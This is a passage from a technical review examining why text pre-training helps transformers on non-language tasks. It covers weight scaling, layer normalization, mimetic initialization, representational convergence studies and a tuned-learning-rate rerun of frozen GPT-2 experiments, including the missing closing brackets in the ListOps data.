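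Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, got a more mixed result with T5-Small. They trained one copy only to delete repeated symbols from random strings, then gave another copy random weights with the same means and standard deviations as the first. Averaged over six tasks, this gave 39 percent of the benefit of ordinary pre-training on text. Using one standard deviation for the whole network worked much worse, so the differences in scale between its parts matter. The scale of the weights seems to account for part of the benefit in transformers, but not all of it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that matching the statistics of GPT-2's weights helped on ListOps and hurt on CIFAR-10.

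### A valley that training does not leave

A good start may also place the network near a good solution. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned the same ImageNet network twice, then tested networks whose weights were weighted averages of the two results. Accuracy stayed high for all of them. When both runs started from random weights, even the same ones, accuracy dropped sharply near the midpoint between the two results. The pre-trained runs also ended much closer together. On ordinary photographs, their final weights were 193 apart, compared with 815 for the random starts.

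Runs from random weights reached different regions, and pre-training determined which region the network ended up in. This counts against Numendil's guess that well-trained networks all end up in one small region of possible weights, at least if taken literally.

To find out whether the network was reusing visual features, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new task's pictures into square blocks and shuffled them. Small blocks destroy shapes, and single-pixel blocks leave only the overall distribution of colours. As the blocks got smaller, the accuracy advantage of pre-training shrank on photographs and clip art, but not on rough line drawings. The advantage in training speed persisted in every case, because smaller blocks slowed down randomly initialised networks far more than pre-trained ones. They concluded that reusing features matters a great deal, but that something else also helps, especially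 with speed.

They attribute the rest to "low-level statistics" of the images. That explanation can't apply directly to a language model, since text and photographs don't share a distribution of pixel colours. Language pre-training could still give gradient descent a smoother path, though.

Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from copies saved at different points during pre-training. The benefit for training speed had begun to level off by the tenth pass through ImageNet, and so had the small benefit for accuracy on line drawings. Accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth pass. In these experiments, the benefit for pictures unlike those in ImageNet came early in pre-training, and later training mostly helped with similar pictures. If language models follow the same pattern, GPT-2 should provide most of the gain on flattened photographs early in its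 training, long before it has learned much about the world.

### Layer normalization

GPT-2 and T5 apply layer normalization before each attention and feedforward sublayer. It scales every token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies the entries by trained factors that normally start at 1. Wu and colleagues noticed that after pre-training on artificial data, the factors before attention were below 0.4 in most layers. They then took a network with ordinary random weights and changed only these factors, setting them all to the same lower value.

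A value of 0.2 raised the news summarization score from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 35.8 for the text-trained model. It also raised accuracy on turning spoken-style requests into formal commands from 38.6 to 56.4 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the text-trained model.

This may be because the network starts by drawing on many tokens about equally, instead of relying on a few random ones. Queries and keys are both multiplied by 0.2, so the scores from comparing them are multiplied by 0.04. If two tokens had scores of 5 and 0, softmax would give the first 99 percent of the weight. After shrinking, the scores are 0.2 and 0, and the weights are 55 and 45 percent.

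Averaged over the six tasks, lowering this one number achieved 21 percent of the benefit of text pre-training, but nearly all of that came from tasks in English. On the two tasks most relevant to far transfer, translating computer code and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, none of the five values Wu and colleagues tried achieved more than a fifth of the benefit.

Training the layer normalization factors also makes a frozen language model usable on other data. GPT-2 recognized 23 percent of the MNIST digits when Lu and colleagues trained only its output layer, and 96 percent when they trained the normalization factors too. But this training doesn't explain the advantage of text pre-training over random weights. On CIFAR-10 images split into patches, it added 6.7 points to both the frozen language model and the frozen random one, so the language model led by 6.5 points with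 or without it.

### Ready-made attention patterns

Many tasks require moving information in the same few ways, such as copying a token from earlier in the sequence or reading the previous one. A layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A network that already has heads for moving information in these ways has less to learn.

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) examines this idea with an artificial reasoning task. The model reads chains of statements such as a = +1 and b = −a and works out each letter's value. Pre-trained BERT had an advantage on this task. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens did not reduce its performance, which suggests that the advantage did not come from knowing what those symbols mean. Before any training on the task, some of BERT's attention heads already linked identical tokens over long distances, and others linked neighbouring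 tokens. The paper hypothesizes that these two kinds of head explain much of the advantage.

If so, it should be possible to build the patterns in by hand. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, did this for vision transformers. They noticed that in pre-trained models, the product of the query and key weights often resembles the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product of the value weights and the layer's output weights resembles a negative identity matrix. So they gave new networks random attention weights with these properties:

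W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7Z + 0.7I

W_V W_proj ≈ 0.4Z − 0.4I

Here I is the identity matrix and Z is random noise. When queries and keys match, a token gives the most weight to tokens whose vectors resemble its own. These include the token itself and its neighbours, because nearby positions have similar position vectors. The negative sign subtracts some of what the token gathers, and Trockman and Kolter suggest this may work like an edge detector.

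On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.4 percent without any pre-training. When Trockman and Kolter instead copied the attention weights and position vectors of a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, the network scored 91.2 percent. On this task, a formula with four adjustable numbers worked about as well as weights learned from more than a million photographs. The comparison slightly favours the formula, because they had tuned the four numbers on CIFAR-10. It also leaves out the feedforward layers, where a pre-trained network may store other things it has learned.

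The same numbers gave gains of 2.8 to 4.1 points on ImageNet with a simple training recipe, but only about half a point with a longer, more elaborate one. They helped less with language. On a large collection of Wikipedia articles, they lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, only from 28.9 to 28.2. GPT-2's own weights do not show the pattern clearly, and some of its signs are reversed. Trockman and Kolter's result is strong evidence that a few built-in patterns can replace pre-trained attention weights, but the patterns that help a language model with photographs may be different.

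The method also works on models other than transformers. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) applies it to Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of comparing all the tokens. Setting Mamba's initial weights by hand to imitate attention let it learn to copy strings much faster. Lu and colleagues' Bit Memory task also requires copying.

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred a pre-trained network's attention patterns to a new network without transferring the weights. The new network learned its own features and performed about as well as a fine-tuned one, though it did worse on pictures unlike those in training. This supports the starting-point view less than it seems to, because the pre-trained network computes its attention separately for each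 picture, so the patterns can contain information about what the picture shows.

The result also depends on the network. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 20 pre-trained models from 11 families. Transfer worked for seven families and failed for four, with scores up to 5.1 percent below those from training from scratch. Giving the new network the same architectural components as the pre-trained one, with random weights, fixed all four failures. An attention pattern that helps one network can therefore hurt performance in another.

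### A preference for simple answers

Pre-training may also help by affecting which solutions a network tends towards. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner is better than any other on average over all conceivable problems. If every sequence of 0s and 1s were equally likely, someone who had just seen a million 1s in a row would still have to give even odds that the next digit is a 0.

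Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are nothing like this. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Almost all conceivable data is incompressible. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real text, sound and image labels compress well, so a learner that favours simple answers can do well on all of them. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into small pictures with one pixel per entry, and a network designed for photographs still learned to classify them well.

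Transformers have some preference for simple sequences before they see any data. Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols and scored each by the length of the shortest block that produces it through repetition, so simpler sequences score lower. Sequences drawn at random averaged 98.36. GPT-2 with random weights averaged 98.00, a tiny difference but far too consistent to be chance. After training on text, the small GPT-2 averaged 60.81 and the large one 46.34.

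On this measure, about 99 percent of the small model's preference came from training. That fits the idea that training on text gives a network a bias that suits many kinds of data. But the measure counts only exact repetition, and language models of GPT-2's generation were known for producing repetitive text. Repetition is a crude form of simplicity, and a tendency towards it may not help much with classifying images of ships and frogs.

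Simplicity also cannot explain everything that a pre-trained network does better. Luo and Shen's GPT-2, for example, was better at memorizing random labels, which have no simple pattern to find.

### What random weights can already do

A frozen language model's success on a new task may owe less to its pre-training than it appears to. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and feedforward layers of small transformers at their random initial weights. They trained only the vectors for the input tokens, the position vectors and the output layer. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks reached 100 percent on four tasks:

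- adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- checking whether parentheses balance

An LSTM of the same width, with all its weights trained, got only 53 percent on the ten-digit sums.

Zhong and Andreas's explanation is that a wide random network already contains many computations, and training the input vectors selects a small part of the network's space in which the right one happens. The network has to be wide for this to work. With vectors of only 16 numbers, the random network scored 1.3 percent on the remainder task, while a fully trained network of that width scored 97.2 percent. This approach also fails on tasks that require storing facts. When the networks had to memorize arbitrary answers to pairs of numbers, the random one got 4.5 percent right and the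 trained one got 80.5 percent. In predicting the next token of simple children's stories, the random network's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely options, compared with about 4 for the trained one.

The random networks also developed attention patterns that appeared to serve a purpose, including some that researchers had previously found in fully trained models. Finding such a pattern in a frozen language model is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the computation from text.

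These results make high scores on tasks such as Bit XOR less significant, but they cannot explain why text-trained weights beat random ones in the same architecture.

### When a starting point becomes an ability

The least-squares formula has no term for where θ₀ came from. The start at (2, 0) might be a lucky guess, or it might come from earlier training on a task in which the answer was twice the first number. In the second case, most people would say that the model had learned something and applied it. Pre-training passes on only weights, so any knowledge that transfers is also a starting point, and the dispute is over whether the starting point contains such knowledge.

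One way to distinguish knowledge from a better starting point is to find the shortest description of the weights that still produces the gain. Few people would call one layer-normalization value or the four numbers in Trockman and Kolter's formula knowledge of the world, even though researchers found them by studying pre-trained networks. If a gain survives only with millions of particular weights in place, as DeiT's did on medical images, a convenient scale for the starting weights doesn't explain it.

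A second distinction is between starting points that make training easier and those that favor correct answers. Well-scaled weights help with almost any data, including random labels, but they contain no information about which answers are correct, so their general benefit is not an ability to solve problems. A preference for simple answers does contain such information, because it reflects an assumption that the world has regularities. If pre-training on text gave a network a good version of this preference, and the network then needed fewer examples for photographs, proteins and arithmetic than one with the best hand-made initialization, it would have gained a general ability to learn, and it would be accurate to call that ability a better starting point but not an objection to do so.

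## The case that language shares structure with other data

Some researchers think the gains come from particular regularities that a network learns from text and that some other data shares, rather than from general knowledge or merely a convenient starting point for training. In text, brackets and clauses nest, names recur, words depend on others that came much earlier, and a few words are very common while most are rare. Computer code has all of these features, and piano music has several. If this explanation is right, transfer should be large where the new data has the same regularities and disappear where it doesn't.

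"Shared structure" can mean three things, and the differences matter for the claim about general AI. It can mean formal structure, a pattern in how tokens are arranged, whatever they stand for. It can mean facts about the world, such as that ships are often found with water, which a model could learn from text and which might help with photographs of ships. Or it can mean convergent representations, where a text model and an image model arrange their vectors alike because both learned from records of the same world.

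Formal structure is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can build it into sequences that have no meaning at all.

### Music, code and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from other data to language. They trained LSTMs on music, code, artificial sequences or one of twelve human languages, then froze the LSTM layers and trained only the word vectors on Spanish. They gave each language its own set of word IDs, so a model could not benefit from words that two languages share.

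Two of the artificial corpora consisted of matching pairs of numbers, which work like opening and closing brackets. In the nested corpus, a program either opened a new pair or closed the most recent open one, producing sequences such as 5 9 9 5. In the flat corpus, pairs could cross, as in 5 9 5 9. The scores below are perplexities on Spanish (lower is better), averaged over five runs.

| Training data for the frozen layers | Perplexity on Spanish |
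| --- | --- |
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish word frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Realistic word frequencies alone helped very little. Pairing tokens helped a great deal, and nesting the pairs gave no further benefit. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had expected hierarchy to matter, since a well-known theory in linguistics treats recursion as the core of the human language faculty. They concluded that the ability to look back at one relevant earlier token was about as useful to these networks as the ability to handle nesting. If that also holds for transfer from text, a gain on ListOps does not prove that a model learned about hierarchy from language.

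The results for human languages best support the idea that transfer follows shared structure. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky counted how many of 49 grammatical features, such as word order, differ between Spanish and each of the other languages. This number accounted for 78 percent of the variance in perplexity. Linguists had compiled the features for other purposes, so nobody could have picked them to fit the result.

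The size of the gains over random words is harder to interpret. In a random sequence, earlier words don't help predict later ones, so an LSTM trained on it probably learns to ignore context. Its frozen layers may therefore be worse than untrained ones, and part of the gap between 493 and 256 may reflect harm from the random data rather than benefit from music. An untrained LSTM would have been a useful comparison. The flat corpus also shared more with Spanish than word frequencies, because the distances between the two members of a pair came from parsed Spanish sentences.

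In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained transformers on music before text. The models had 33,000 to about 400,000 weights, compared with GPT-2's 124 million. After training on piano performances and then making three passes through a sample of Wikipedia text, the smallest model reached a perplexity of 373, compared with 423 for one that started from random weights. Music generated by a simple program worked equally well (372), although three times as much music was needed. The program mostly repeated short motifs, shifted them up or down, or changed some notes. Its music had no harmony or long-range plan, so whatever the networks learned from the piano performances probably wasn't very musical.

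Training on music, then poetry, then prose reduced the perplexity further, to 349. Nomura compared this with a model trained on prose alone for about the same number of steps, which scored 367. But the step count left out the training on music, and poetry is itself English text. The prose-only model also did better than the model trained on music and less prose, which scored 373. The music may not have been worth the computation for someone who just wants a good language model.

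Both studies are about learning language, and the regularity that helps a network learn Spanish may not be the one that helps GPT-2 with photographs. But they show that what a network learns from one kind of data can help it with another, even when the two share no tokens, topics or facts.

### Data that teaches a network to learn from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn quickly from a few examples in its prompt. It matters here because picking up new tasks sounds much more general than matching brackets. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which properties of the training data produce this ability, without using any language data.

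Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels in its weights. For the test, they took two characters that the model had never seen, randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1, showed the model four labeled examples of each, and had it label another example. Memorized labels don't help in this test, and random guessing is right half the time.

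In-context learning appeared only when the training data was bursty and had many rare classes. "Bursty" means that items come in clusters, as a person's name does in a news story. In the bursty sequences, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning, as did raising the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600. It also improved when a character's label could change between sequences, just as a word's meaning can change between texts but usually stays the same within one.

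With these changes, models that learned well from the prompt tended to store less in their weights. Models could do both when some classes were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the class with rank x proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1, the most common class appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. That value gave the best balance between the two abilities, and it is close to the one that describes word frequencies in many languages.

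The network's design also mattered. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the new characters, even after an extensive search for good settings.

Chan and colleagues ask whether uneven data might explain why text pre-training helped with offline reinforcement learning in Reid and colleagues' experiments while image pre-training did not, but they don't test this. Numendil proposes induction heads as a mechanism. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In bursty data, an item that has appeared once is likely to appear again soon, so training on such data would favor these heads.

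This is the most interesting result for the shared-structure view, because a formal property of the data produced an ability that isn't tied to particular content. But the test was narrow. The model had never seen the two characters, but it had seen many sequences of characters and labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ability would extend to a task with an unfamiliar format.

### When resemblance does not predict transfer

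The view that language shares structure with other data is testable only if its proponents specify the relevant structure before the experiment. Almost any two sets of sequences have something in common, so they could explain either result afterwards. If a model trained on text does well on proteins, they can point out that amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein, just as distant words may depend on each other. They can explain a poor result by saying that proteins have no grammar.

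In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained transformers first on one kind of procedural data, meaning sequences that a simple program generates, then on 250,000 molecules, and finally on predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Chemists often write a molecule as a string in which brackets mark branches and matching digits mark the two ends of a ring. Some models were first trained on nested brackets, which resemble the branches, or on crossing brackets, which resemble the rings. Others were first trained on reversing a string, which has no obvious counterpart in the notation.

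Reversal reduced the final error by 4.8 percent, crossing brackets by 3.5 percent, and nested brackets by 1.3 percent. Each figure averages only three runs, and the difference between reversal and crossing brackets is well within the variation between runs. Still, the more molecule-like tasks clearly had no advantage in the end. They gave the larger head start early in training on molecules, but the lead soon faded as the network learned the same patterns from the molecules themselves.

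When Friedemann and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the procedural data, keeping token frequencies and sequence lengths the same, the benefit vanished. The benefit therefore depended on some kind of structure, but how similar two structures looked to a person was a poor guide to which would help. This may be because reversing a string trains attention to fetch a token from an exact position, which is useful for nearly every task. The tasks would then share an operation more than a pattern, which is hard to distinguish from the ready-made attention patterns in the starting-point view.

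### Facts about the world in text

Language models learn a great deal from text about things they can't see. Colour is a good example because psychologists have mapped how people perceive it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the vectors that language models gave them. They also counted which colours tend to occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs. Both methods produced arrangements of the colours that roughly matched human perception. With only 20 words, this is a small demonstration, but the resemblance can't come from brackets or word frequencies.

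The benefit Han and colleagues found from text about how things look is probably another case of facts transferring. But code, mathematics and science also helped, and they contain little about how things look, so facts can explain only part of the results.

Factual knowledge probably doesn't explain many of the other gains. Facts about the world don't help with Bit XOR. Knowledge about ships could help with CIFAR-10 only if training connected pictures of ships to the vectors that GPT-2 already uses to represent ships in text, because the patches of pixels aren't labelled as parts of a ship. That connection would be much easier to learn if images and text were already structured in similar ways.

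### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. On this view, images and texts would be different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of either would have to represent that world.

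Comparing a text model with an image model is not straightforward, because their vectors have different lengths and no common axes. Huh and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures whose vectors were closest in the image model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in the language model. If four of the ten belong to the same items, that item scores 0.4. For n items and k neighbours, the overall score is the average

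(1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

where Nᵢ is the set of neighbours of item i and the bars count the members that both sets contain. Identical arrangements would score 1. Unrelated ones would score k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 here. Since it is unclear which layers to compare, Huh and colleagues tried all pairs of layers and kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image models. Those that shared more neighbours also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. The highest overlap was about sixteen times the chance level, but still only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

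They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some training methods teach a network to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs that don't. Under certain conditions, the best possible vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations then satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If each of two events makes up 10 percent of observations and the pair makes up 5 percent, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is log 5. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Pictures and descriptions then have the same probabilities as the events, so both networks end up with the same products between vectors.

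Real captions don't satisfy that assumption. A picture of a harbour has many correct descriptions, most of which leave out nearly everything in it. Huh and colleagues also ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the modality with less information to limit how far two models can agree. Consistent with this, the models agreed more when captions were longer and more detailed.

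Huh and colleagues also restrict the hypothesis to systems that must do well on many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane might share very little. This restriction makes the hypothesis a weak explanation for Lu and colleagues' result on proteins, where text has no obvious advantage as a view of the same reality. Huh and colleagues still cite that study and Mirchandani and colleagues' 2023 work as evidence that models trained to generate text capture statistical relations in other modalities.

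### Retests of the convergence

In 2026, several groups examined whether the agreement was an artefact of the measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can look more alike without being more alike. Long vectors make models resemble each other by chance when there are few items to compare, and some models in the original study had vectors with eight times as many dimensions as there were items. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest score among many pairs tends to be higher than the highest among a few.

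Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeating the calculation many times, and counting only agreement above what nearly all the shuffled versions reached. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

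*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. The measure takes the shortest network of links connecting all 1,024 items in each model and counts the links that two models share. This count also grew with model size, and across 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour scores.

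When You and colleagues also required the lengths to match, agreement fell quickly. At a setting where a 10 percent mismatch cuts a link's contribution to about 39 percent, the scores for neighbours and links fell to 39 and 35 percent of their earlier values. At a setting ten times as strict, only about 6 percent remained. These scores fit an average mismatch of very roughly 15 to 20 percent, so the models' distances were not wildly different. But the advantage of larger models, which is what "converging" refers to, faded as the requirement became stricter.

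A more damaging result is that image and language models agree much less when there are more items to search. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree simply because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same test pictures but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

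*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues in reply that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale. If the number of neighbours stays at ten while the collection grows, those ten lie ever closer to the item, so the test becomes stricter. Koepke and colleagues' own data support this, since agreement stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 percent of the collection. But with ten neighbours, pairs of models from the same modality still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a strict test does not eliminate all agreement. The two sides disagree less about the data than about whether rough agreement counts as convergence.

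Better captions did not raise the agreement between text and image models to the level found between two image models. With captions written for the ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks the similarity of every pair of pictures, it reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two image models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share broad categories but organize the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly, because within single categories, such as one breed of dog, agreement was 77 to 85 percent of that between image models.

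They also checked whether the trend had continued in newer language models. It had partly continued when models were measured by how well they predict text or by a common-sense test, but it had levelled off on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On those tests, the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement with the image model worse than a simple average would. This weakens the case that ever more capable language models will come to represent the visual world as image models do. However, the image model stayed the same, and a better one might raise the limit.

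*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Huh and colleagues had similarly reported a very weak trend in their first attempts, which used kernel alignment. They defend the nearest-neighbour measure by arguing that two models don't need to agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates.

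Other critics accept that models' representations are similar but reject the claim that they converge to reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that Huh and colleagues define reality as a probability distribution over events, and representations can't converge to something that isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a vector occurs with horses and also with cows seen in the dark, it might stand for "horse", with occasional mistakes, or for "horse or cow in the dark". Correlations fit both readings, so even if two models' representations matched perfectly, it could still be unclear what their vectors stand for. This matters less for transfer, since an arrangement of vectors can be useful whatever the vectors stand for.

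### Which kind of sharing would count as general knowledge

Convergent representations would support the claim best. If training on text produced the same model of the world as training on images or sound, then what a network learned from text would be relevant to any task about that world, and would form one body of knowledge rather than a collection of separate tricks. There is decent evidence of convergence for broad categories, and CIFAR-10 requires only broad distinctions, such as telling ships from frogs. But the comparisons give language models captions, so they don't show that GPT-2 represents images sensibly when it receives them as pixels. No study of convergence described here tests whether language models whose representations are more similar to those of image models also gain more from fine-tuning on images.

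Text contains an enormous range of facts about the world. If these facts transferred to other tasks, a model could be said to have general knowledge in the way a well-read person does. But this would not explain gains on tasks that don't require facts about the world, such as ListOps, so it can't account for all the gains.

Formal structure usually gives the least support to the claim about general AI. A network that has learned to look back for a matching token has learned something real, but few people would call it knowledge of the world or general intelligence. In-context learning is the exception. If the uneven, clustered character of text teaches a network to work out new tasks from a few examples, a purely formal property has produced something close to a general ability to learn. To support the claim, that ability would have to work on tasks whose form is also new and cause the gains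 after fine-tuning, neither of which Chan and colleagues tested.

One experiment could separate facts from formal structure fairly well. A program would replace every noun, verb and adjective with another word of the same part of speech, keeping the replacements consistent within each document but choosing new ones for the next. "Ship" might become "spoon" throughout one article and "uncle" throughout another. This would preserve grammar, nesting, repetition and clustering but remove any stable facts about ships. If a model trained on such text gained as much on photographs as one trained on the original, facts about the world would not be needed to explain the gain. A much smaller gain would suggest that formal structure alone is not enough.

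## Does the gain survive a fair comparison?

The score of a network trained from scratch depends on the network's size, how long it is trained and how carefully researchers choose the settings. A pre-trained model can score much higher because pre-training helped it or because the from-scratch model was poor. To find out which, researchers have to rerun the comparison with a from-scratch model of suitable size, trained for long enough and with well-chosen settings.

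The learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent, has caused the most trouble of any setting. If it is too low, the network learns little before training stops, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot and accuracy collapses. The best value varies between networks and can differ between random and pre-trained weights in the same network.

### The frozen transformer with a tuned learning rate

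Lu and colleagues froze most of GPT-2 and trained the rest on non-language tasks, using a learning rate of 0.001 for everything except the protein task. Rothermel and colleagues reran four of the seven tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They picked the best learning rate and stopping point on validation data, which are examples kept out of both training and the final test. The code Lu and colleagues released had no validation set.

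The comparison covered four versions of GPT-2. The weights started either random or pre-trained on text, and the attention and feedforward layers were either frozen or trained with the rest of the model. The figures after ± are standard errors over the three runs.

| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, flattened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, random | 38.9 ± 0.3% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2 ± 0.3% |
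| Frozen, pre-trained | 46.1 ± 0.3% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7 ± 1.4% |
| Fully trained, from random weights | 57.6 ± 0.8% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0 ± 0.7% |
| Fully trained, from pre-trained weights | 56.3 ± 0.9% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8 ± 0.3% |

Lu and colleagues' main finding, that a frozen language model roughly matches a fully trained transformer, does not hold in a fair comparison. The frozen language model trails the network trained from scratch by 11.5 points on ListOps and by 7.3 on flattened CIFAR-10. The original experiments made full training look bad because they used a learning rate of 0.001, just below the point where fully trained networks collapse. On flattened CIFAR-10, any lower rate would have reversed the ranking. On ListOps, the order of the four versions was different at every rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried between 0.00001 and 0.001, so an experimenter who chose one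 rate in advance could have reached almost any conclusion.

The bottom two rows matter more for the claim about general AI, because they compare the same network, fully trained, with and without text. On ListOps, text pre-training gave no gain. The pre-trained network scored 1.3 points lower, which is about one standard error of the difference and so means little. On CIFAR-10 in patches the two tied. On MNIST the pre-trained network made about a quarter fewer errors, though both were nearly perfect. Only flattened CIFAR-10 shows a substantial gain, of 5.8 points, and that one is more than seven times its standard error. (The study's text gives the margin as 4.8 points, but the scores in its tables differ by 5.8.)

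DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, showed the same pattern. Pre-training added 5.8 points on flattened CIFAR-10 but lowered the score by 0.7 points on the version split into patches.

Pre-training on text did help the frozen networks on all four tasks. This fits the later conference version, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, where Lu, Grover and colleagues (2022) write that pre-training on language "can improve performance and compute efficiency" on non-language tasks. But the size of the benefit changed a great deal in the rerun, and careful tuning didn't always shrink it. The frozen language model's lead over the frozen random network fell from 6.3 points to 0.5 on MNIST but grew from 2.5 to 10.5 on flattened CIFAR-10.

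Pre-training also changed how quickly the fully trained networks learned. Rothermel and colleagues counted the steps each network needed to match the frozen language model's best score. On flattened CIFAR-10, the pre-trained network needed 53,000 steps and the randomly initialized one needed 180,000. The pre-trained network was also faster on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 in patches, but it was slower on ListOps, needing 190,000 steps to the random network's 100,000. ListOps requires parsing nested expressions, so one would expect pre-training to give a head start there if text had taught GPT-2 that skill.

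If training stops too early, a network that only learns faster can appear to learn better. All the runs on flattened CIFAR-10 ended after 300,000 steps of eight pictures each, or 60 passes through the training set. At that point the pre-trained network classified 91 percent of its training pictures correctly and the random network only 74 percent, so the random network had not finished fitting its data. But there is little sign that it was about to catch up, because its accuracy on new pictures was 61.7 percent at the end and 62.0 percent at the stopping point chosen on validation data.

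### Missing brackets in ListOps

Rothermel and colleagues also found two faults in the ListOps data that Lu and colleagues' code produced. The expressions are 500 to 2,000 tokens long, but the code cut each one off after 512. It also dropped all the closing brackets, because it kept only items that contained a letter or a digit. It kept the opening brackets because each is attached to the name of an operation.

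Without closing brackets, an expression can have several answers. For example, `[MAX 0 [MIN 1 4] 3 [SUM 2 7] ]` equals 9. Removing the closing brackets leaves `[MAX 0 [MIN 1 4 3 [SUM 2 7`, and it is unclear whether the 3 belongs to the MIN list or the MAX list. If the MIN list runs to the end of the expression, the answer is 1.

A network can still beat random guessing on such data without parsing anything. It can learn, for example, that an expression beginning with MAX tends to have a large answer. So the 38.4 percent that Lu and colleagues reported for their frozen language model, and its lead of about four points over a frozen random network, are poor evidence about how well either network handles hierarchy. After the repair, with tuned learning rates, the frozen language model reached 46.1 percent and led by 7.2 points. Because the rerun included both the repair and the tuning, we can't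 tell how much of the change came from each.

The Long Range Arena code contained the same faults until shortly before the rerun. Those faults may also have lowered the benchmark's published ListOps scores, which Ballout and colleagues used as their comparison.

### Where 58.7 and 29.0 percent come from

The best-known figures for the claim about general AI come from Ballout and colleagues' abstract. Pre-trained language models averaged 58.7 percent on ListOps, compared with 29.0 percent for transformers trained from scratch, so pre-training seems to double the score.

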